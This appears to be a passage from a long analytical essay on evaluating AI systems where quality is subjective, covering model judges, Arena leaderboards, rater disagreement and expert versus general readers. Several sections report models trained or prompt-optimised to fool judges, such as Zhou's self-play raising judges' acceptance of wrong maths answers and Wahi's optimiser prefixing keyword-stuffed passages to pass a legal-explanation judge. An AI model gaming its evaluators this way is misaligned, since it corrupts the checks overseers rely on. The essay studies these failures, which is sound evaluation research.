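pass rate = a × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Even a judge that accepts everything can only reach a pass rate of 1, so

pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − a

This bound follows from the arithmetic, so no experiment could falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. How close the gap comes to the bound is more informative.

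| Task and model | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, little reasoning, Qwen3 4B | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Maths, little reasoning, Qwen3 8B | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Maths, full reasoning, Qwen3 4B | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Factual questions, Qwen3 4B | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The danger is greatest where a model is often wrong, usually on tasks near the limit of its ability. On easier tasks the model gives few wrong answers, so judges have few chances to mistake one for a right answer.

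Win rates have a similar limit, but it is too loose to offer practical protection. If careful raters would give a system a 52% win rate against some opponent, a judge can overstate that rate by at most 48 points.

### Adding more judges

A common defence is to use several judges from different companies. Zhou showed Qwen3 4B's answers to judges that had played no part in its training, and they accepted the same mistakes. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers before the self-play and 57% afterwards. The share rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3 14B, a larger relative of the original judge.

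Zhou then formed a strict panel that passed an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it. In the run Zhou reports in most detail, the panel passed 44% of wrong answers before self-play and 55% afterwards. That was the mildest of three runs, and the average after training was 65%. For 117 problems in the first run, all three judges accepted the trained model's wrong answer although none had accepted its earlier one.

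Zhou describes this as a shared blind spot. The judges did tend to make mistakes on the same answers, but that explains only part of the 55%. Most of it is because each judge had become easy to fool. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would still have passed 47% (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918).

Training with the panel itself as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel passed from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which had no role in that training, rose from 56% to 85%.

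### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most successful remedy was to make the judge solve the problem before assessing the answer it was given. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer and reject when in doubt, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution, and counted a pass only if the two answers matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2% on a sample of 128 problems, even though the judge could still see the other answer. Hiding that answer gave about the same rate on the full test set.

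This works because Qwen3 4B can solve about 93% of these problems on its own, so it can check responses against its own answers. In the Gemma experiment, the solving judge could also use up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of the improvement there may have come from the extra room to reason.

The remedy doesn't help when the judge can't do the task. Zhou had a judge pick from up to 16 programs per programming problem, without any training. With a single program, the judge's approval rate was 20 points higher than the share of programs that worked. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, though the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Having the judge commit to its own solution first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3 8B, but raised it from 59 to 64 for the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

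The loan question has no single correct answer for the judge to match replies against. A judge could write its own letter of advice first, but a different letter might be just as good. If the judge then favoured replies that resembled its own, developers would learn to match its preferences, including any preference for long replies. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that a judge might commit to a list of criteria instead of an answer. This would prevent the judge from changing its criteria in response to a fluent reply, but longer replies would still tend to cover more of them.

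The closest evidence from open-ended tasks comes from Jeong and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o mini was harder to mislead when it assessed each answer alone before comparing the two. But they did not train a system to beat this procedure, and Zhou's results are a reason to test the procedure against such a system before relying on it.

### Agents and prompts tuned to a judge

Developers can tune a system to a judge without training the system, by rewriting its instructions and keeping whichever version scores best. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of doing this automatically for AI agents that review contracts and code. One model judge checked whether an agent's explanation of a legal problem matched a human reviewer's explanation. The optimiser, another language model, found that this judge weighted certain keywords heavily. It changed the agent's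 instructions so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems.

This is a clear case of subjective evaluation hacking, though not a precise measurement. The suites that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases each, and Wahi ran each test once. In a suite that small, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no whole number out of 13 gives 80%, so the two rates must come from different numbers of cases.

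A standard precaution is to keep some test cases away from the optimiser. In Wahi's largest suite, one round of changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the cases the optimiser could see and by 10.5 points on 19 cases it couldn't. This is some evidence that the new instructions weren't merely fitted to particular contracts. It can't rule out that they were fitted to the judge, because the same kind of model judge marked both sets, and instructions that score well with that judge on 81 contracts will probably score well on another 19.

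Wahi also tried to fix a judge of code quality by rewriting its grading instructions. Four rounds of rewriting left its agreement with the reference scores at or below the original 46%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 52%. Like Zhou's remedy, this changed the order of the judge's work instead of telling it to be more careful. But the gain is three more code collections out of 54, and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

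Tuning to one judge can also raise scores with another. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, rewrote the instructions for four models that answered questions from Swiss law exams. A lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, guided one set of rewrites and a strict judge, DeepSeek-V3, guided the other. Each judge gave higher marks after the rewriting it had guided, by between 2.8 and 6.7 points out of 100. The strict judge's marks on 2,541 test questions are the most revealing:

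| Model answering | Original instructions | Tuned to the strict judge | Tuned to the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 |

For three of the four models, the strict judge preferred the instructions tuned to the lenient judge over those tuned to itself, which suggests that the rewriting did not mainly exploit quirks of the judge that guided it. Elganayni and colleagues found that strict feedback filled the instructions with narrow rules about particular cases, while lenient feedback produced general advice on structuring a legal analysis.

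Some of the improvement is probably real. The original instructions were restrictive, and in one case their wording had kept the model from the right answer. But a gain that carries over to a second judge is weak evidence of quality, because wrong answers also carried over in Zhou's experiment. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible, but all ten were also longer than before. Answers selected this way can't represent the rest, and only blind marking by lawyers could show how much of the extra length was useful.

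### When tuning to a judge helps people

Optimising for a judge can produce better systems. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a 2026 post on the University of New Hampshire's site, discusses search systems that use a model judge to reorder their results. People who assessed the reordered results also found them better. The post doesn't give the size of the improvement but presents it as well established.

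The post warns about what could happen after researchers confirm that a judge agrees with people. Developers may then build the same judge, or one like it, into their search systems. The leaderboard would then rank systems that differ from the ones on which the researchers checked the judge, and a system may rank highly because it uses the judge's own signal. The post gives the extreme example of defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-based method. BM25 would then get a perfect score, however poor its results were.

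The post questions most technical safeguards because developers can also build anything an evaluator uses into their systems. They can train against a panel of judges, as Zhou did, or against many versions of a prompt. The post therefore recommends checking the judge against new human judgments of the current systems in every round of evaluation. This is good advice, but the post goes too far in treating human judgment as something developers can't build into a system. Developers can train reward models on past human votes, and Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers from systems trained in that way. New judgments help most when the raters have the time and knowledge to spot mistakes.

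In OpenAI's GDPval study, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5 that addressed faults they had seen in its work. They told the model to turn its documents and slides into images, inspect them, and fix any cut-off or overlapping text. They also asked for no more than four sentences in the message accompanying the files, and warned against "extra verbosity". With this prompt, GPT-5's win rate with blinded experts rose by five percentage points, equivalent to about 11 of the 220 tasks.

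So a system can win more human comparisons while following instructions to write less. Brevity may explain little of the improvement, though, because most of the prompt dealt with formatting. The share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of runs in which the model looked at its own work rose from 15% to 97%. A client would welcome those changes, so optimising for a human win rate also served the user in this case.

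Zhou's maths model had little room to improve because the answer format limited its reasoning, while GPT-5's slides had obvious faults that a prompt could fix. Under the formula at the start of this section, optimisation is more likely to bring real gains when the available changes differ a lot in how much they help (a large q).

### The best of twenty equal variants

A company that tests several variants on Arena and releases the highest scorer can raise its score without making any of its models better. Every score contains some luck, and the highest one usually contains more good luck than the others.

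If N variants are equally good and their scores differ only through random voting, the winner's score is too high on average by

E(N) = N × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

standard errors. Here φ is the bell curve, Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. For 20 variants, the result is 1.87.

Near a 50% win rate, the standard error of a win rate from n votes is 0.5/√n, and one Elo point changes the probability of winning by about 0.00144. Dividing the first number by the second gives a standard error of about 347/√n Elo points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires for a rating, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

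| Equal variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Elo points after 1,000 votes each | Elo points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

In November 2026, 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena's text leaderboard, so a 21-point gain from luck would have covered most of that gap.

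*The Leaderboard Illusion* brought this problem to wide attention in April 2025. The researchers found that Meta tested 27 unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena in a single month, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten in the first three months of the year. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models appear on the leaderboard. They became suspicious when Arena seemed to show one of those models to voters less often than its rivals.

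The researchers tested the effect of luck by entering the same small Cohere model twice under different codenames. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped and that the difference was noise. That is true, since the standard errors were about 11 points, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

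The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing 20 variants added about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper puts the gain at about 100 points for only ten. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. The objection is fair, because by the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, which is very wide for versions of one model. Arena estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14, though ties would lower that somewhat by making the results less noisy.

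### Luck fades, but taste remains

Arena's main defence is that the effect of luck disappears as new votes come in. If a variant starts with 1,000 votes and an excess of 21 points, and old and new votes count equally, the excess falls to 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 2 after 9,000. Arena could remove the excess at once by discarding the votes from before the release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it didn't give a reason.

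New votes can't remove the effect of voters' taste. Suppose the true popularity of the 20 variants varies with a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the standard error. The winner will then score about 29 points above the average variant. Around half of that lead is luck and will disappear in new votes, but the other half will remain because voters do prefer that variant. The company has found its best model if they prefer it for its better advice, but if they prefer it for its flattery or length, new voters with the same taste will confirm the wrong choice.

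For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that had performed about equally well in internal tests. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point difference is hard to explain by luck alone, but the scores don't show what voters preferred about the higher-scoring version.

Private testing also gives companies data to train on. The researchers estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. The researchers also trained models on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a model judge scores Arena-Hard, so the result can't show how people would have voted. But it is good evidence that a system can learn to do well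 on the kind of request one leaderboard uses without improving much elsewhere.

### Llama 4 and Arena's rules

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it published the Arena score of only one model, which ranked near the top, as TechCrunch reported. The votes were blind, but the model was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, not the version Meta released to the public. It was one of the models that fell in the ranking when Arena corrected for emojis and positive tone, so style had contributed to its success.

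*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) said that investors were using Chatbot Arena scores to assess billions of dollars of investment. Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). This revenue doesn't show that the rankings favour anyone, but it gives Arena a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

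Arena denied having an unstated policy for favoured companies and said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In the same reply, it promised to state explicitly that any company could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

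In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that it had tested anonymously before release. The label covers more models than the original promise did, but the rule now requires only "enough fresh votes", without giving a number. That year, Arena also strengthened its filter for conversations in which users tried to identify the model, and began removing votes from people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary.

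Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Llama 4 problem more directly. A company that wants a public score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended.

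Arena hasn't adopted the paper's two most important proposals, which were to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three. Companies may still test as many variants as Arena has capacity for, see the results privately, and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Today, Meta could therefore still test 27 variants and publish only one score, provided it released the model it had tested.

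A company could also adjust a model's style without retraining it. The 30 April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a company choose a public model's system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. An instruction to be warm and thorough might have been enough to gain votes. The current rules are undated but appear to be newer, and they no longer mention this option.

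Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents partly by what happens while people use them, such as whether users download the files an agent makes or have to correct it. Downloads may be better evidence of usefulness than votes, since someone who downloads a file probably wanted it. But these measures can reward the wrong thing too. Until the end of September, the "steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, and one that got everything right the first time received no credit. Arena has since changed the formula. In October, it also changed how it measures agents' reliability on the command line, and it now uses a model judge to identify failed commands.

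## Can disagreement about subjective quality be settled?

Suppose nobody has gamed the comparison. The raters are careful, they don't know which system wrote which reply, and there are no facts for them to get wrong. On the loan question, half of them still prefer the 80-word reply and half the 300-word one. Whether anyone can settle that disagreement depends on its cause.

### What agreement measures

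Inter-rater agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same winner. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the 71% agreement among GDPval's experts corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. Kappa doesn't measure whether raters are right, since they may share a bias.

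Low agreement between raters can come from noise, as when a tired rater misreads a sentence, or from vague instructions. If asked which reply is "better", one rater may imagine a user in a hurry and another a user who wants to think things over. Raters may also have different tastes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing mistakes and clarifying the task where possible, but recording any disagreement that comes from raters' own beliefs and experience.

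Taste seems to matter a lot. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, excluding pairs where every preference was slight. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find the causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Unclear requests contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters disagreed about whether a 356-word reply or a 53-word one was better.

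These causes are the researchers' interpretations, and they agreed with one another only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The figures still complicate length correction, because a single length coefficient describes the average preference, which many of these raters didn't share.

### How a majority vote hides two groups

Suppose five raters compare short and long replies to 100 requests. Three always prefer the short reply and two always prefer the long one, so the short replies win all 100 comparisons by majority vote. If someone who always prefers long replies replaces one of the three, the long replies win all 100. Testing another 1,000 requests with the original raters wouldn't have revealed that the result depends on who the raters are.

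No rater in the study sees a modest advantage for the short replies, although their 60% share of individual votes could suggest that everyone does. Agreement between raters can't reveal the split either. In a large population where 60% of people always choose the short reply and 40% always choose the long one, two random raters agree 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. The win rate and the agreement would be the same if everyone instead chose the short reply at random 60% of the time.

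Asking the same people again would tell the two cases apart. Raters with firm tastes would repeat their own choices every time, while those choosing at random would do so only 52% of the time. Researchers could test whether vague instructions cause the disagreement by telling a new group that the user wants to send a message tonight and seeing whether agreement rises.

In the benchmark from *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis from eight AI systems captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of the three possible cases. Claude 3 Haiku came first when one rater was left out and last when another was. Systems that used more emojis generally scored higher, but only one rater strongly favoured extra emojis. Another favoured them slightly, and the third not at all.

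More sentences couldn't have fixed this. With an unlimited number of them, the reliability of the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

reliability = s² / (s² + d²/n)

where s² is the variation between systems that raters see in common, d² is the variation in their individual opinions of the systems, and n is the number of raters. Only more raters can shrink the last term. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 raters, though an estimate based on three people is rough. Many preference datasets have even fewer raters per pair. In one that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, two experts judged each pair and disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the "majority" often depended on the tie rule.

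*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) makes a similar objection to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a single quality score regardless of who is voting. The paper instead draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences fairly. Publishing a separate ranking for each group of voters would be simpler, but it requires many votes. In one dataset that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses, the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes on 15 models, or about 13 votes per pair of models. With so few votes per pair, chance alone would make some groups appear to disagree.

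Model judges also tend to hide the split. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges consistently named a winner even when people were divided, and that this penalised systems for asking the user to clarify an unclear request. For the loan question, asking "Do you want a short message to send, or advice on the whole situation?" might serve both groups of users better than either reply.

### Preferences that nobody has put into words

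Researchers could also try to settle disagreement by writing down what counts as good. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured the limits of this approach. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts from seven fields, using decisions people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers upvoted.

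The team compared three ways of predicting the decisions. The first used only checks a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud, and had a language model apply them. For the third, the team trained a language model on the texts and decisions so it could also learn patterns nobody had written down.

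They scored each method by how often it ranked a successful text above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 50%. For upvotes on short stories from a Reddit forum, stated criteria (including the program's checks) reached 66.5% and the trained model 79.2%. The share of predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore

(66.5 − 50) / (79.2 − 50) = 57%

In coding, maths, law and journalism, stated criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the trained model could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%, with the lowest shares (61% to 66%) in peer review and creative writing. Individual tasks varied more widely. For example, criteria captured everything the model could predict about which stories made best-of lists, and about 85% of what it could predict about upvotes on jokes.

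Longer lists of criteria didn't close the gap. On the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 60.7% to 66.5%, and the team estimates that no list would exceed 66.8%. The criteria favoured stories with escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model put more weight on rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

These percentages leave out noise and purely personal taste, which the trained model can't predict. The model may also have learned cues unrelated to quality. The team removed the ones it found, but it doesn't claim to have proved that the remainder is tacit knowledge, meaning things people know but can't state. The result is still good evidence that people can share a preference they can't write down. A detailed checklist may therefore raise agreement among raters partly by leaving out things that readers value.

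### A model judge's taste in stories

A single model judge would give more consistent verdicts, but its taste might be poor. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant also makes its writing more predictable. If the same training taught models to prefer predictable writing when judging, original stories would lose.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Every version wrote stories for ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The researchers measured predictability by the probability another language model gave to each successive word or part of a word.

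Training made OLMo-2's stories 7% to 9% less surprising and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less surprising. But no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by even one percentage point when the question was which story was better. There were only ten prompts, so the data can't rule out a rise of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

The word "creative" caused a much bigger problem. To test basic competence, the researchers showed each judge a story beside the same words in random order. The table shows how often each judge chose the real story.

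| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before training as an assistant | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, three later stages | 47–48% | 97–98% |
| Zephyr, before training as an assistant | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after learning from example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, final version | 40% | 98% |

One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled text as more creative 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it rated text as creative for being unusual, whether or not the text made sense. Most of the other trained judges tended to answer "A" regardless of which text came first.

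These models have only 7 billion parameters, and a leading model would be unlikely to be fooled by scrambled text. But the study shows how much one word in the question can matter, and the scrambled-text test is easy enough to run on any judge of fiction. Passing it proves very little about literary taste. Even when asked which story was better, these judges preferred a story written for the right prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

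### Expert and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared experts' preferences in fiction with those of general readers. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and examples. They later fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the 50 authors.

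The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

| Share choosing the AI excerpt | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

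The shares in the top two rows are converted from the published odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so the AI share is √OR / (1 + √OR). For example, an odds ratio of 1.87 gives an AI share of 58%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports more lopsided figures for the experts, with 82.7% for human writing before fine-tuning and 62% for AI writing afterwards. A majority vote among three independent readers would turn the individual shares into almost exactly those numbers, so the two papers probably report the same verdicts, counted differently.

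Experts and general readers disagreed about the quality of prompted AI writing, so a pooled win rate depends on how many of each took part. Three experts and 19 general readers judged each pair of texts. The AI's win rate is 53% if all their verdicts are pooled, but 42% if the two groups are weighted equally.

The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.67 against 0.08 to 0.26. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes. Inattention could have lowered it too, although readers who chose the fine-tuned AI 70% of the time weren't just guessing. Similar training may have given the experts similar tastes, so their agreement doesn't prove them right.

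Some experts may have recognised the prompted AI's style. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted AI's excerpts as machine-written, but only 3% of excerpts from the fine-tuned AI. Experts were less likely to choose excerpts with higher detection scores. They may have disliked the clichés themselves, or they may have marked the text down because the clichés suggested that a machine wrote it.

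Similar differences appear across earlier studies. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed five datasets covering 101 readers. Business students preferred AI texts 58% of the time, literature students 23%, and two groups of literary experts 13% and 2%. Those figures exaggerate the effect of expertise, because the business students compared AI with average writers and one of the expert groups compared it with stories from *The New Yorker*. Marco and colleagues also modelled what each reader valued and found that most general readers cared more about readable, richly worded prose, while most experts cared more about themes, rhythm and emotional variety.

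Both tastes are legitimate. A literary magazine has good reason to follow the experts, and a publisher of holiday reading to follow its customers.

### Can outcomes replace opinion?

For some tasks, people can check their judgments against what happens later. In the 2024 comparison of research ideas, experts rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose preferred topics, was randomly assigned an idea from them, and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts who didn't know where the ideas had come from wrote 181 reviews of the results.

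| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. The difference becomes significant on three of the four measures if every review counts as a separate result, but this overstates the evidence because several reviews concern the same project.

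The early scores predicted the later ones poorly. The correlation between an idea's early and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement scores on AI ideas it was −0.32, though with 24 ideas even that could be chance.

Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work, and some had given credit for ambitious plans. One AI proposal called for native speakers to rate the results, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced planned human studies in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions.

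This is strong evidence that careful, blind experts can be impressed by ideas that don't work well in practice. The later scores are still experts' opinions, though informed by results. The people working on human ideas spent an average of 113 hours on them, compared with 94 for AI ideas, which may have helped the human ideas a little. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

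Few teams could repeat an exercise that takes about 100 hours per idea. Automation may reduce the work in fields where a computer can run the experiment. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that can carry out hundreds of model-written ideas in parallel. In one of its test settings, the system ran over 90% of the ideas from two Claude models.

Many other subjective tasks have some outcome. Researchers can judge an advertisement by its sales, a tutor's explanation by a follow-up test, and a market report's forecasts by later events, though those events wouldn't show whether the report was clear. The loan question has an outcome too, but a friendship could survive bad advice or end despite good advice, so researchers would need to follow many users.

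Outcomes can also conflict. In Spangher and colleagues' data on research papers, the criteria that predicted citations agreed only weakly with those that predicted prizes (a rank correlation of 0.47), so someone would still have to decide whether citations or prizes matter more.

Fiction may have no outcome that is independent of taste. Sales, prizes and upvotes reflect somebody's preference, and sales also depend on marketing and the author's fame. Whether people finish a novel is probably better evidence than a vote on a 450-word excerpt, because finishing takes hours. But it would still be evidence about those readers, and a critic who found the novel dull would have no reason to change their mind.
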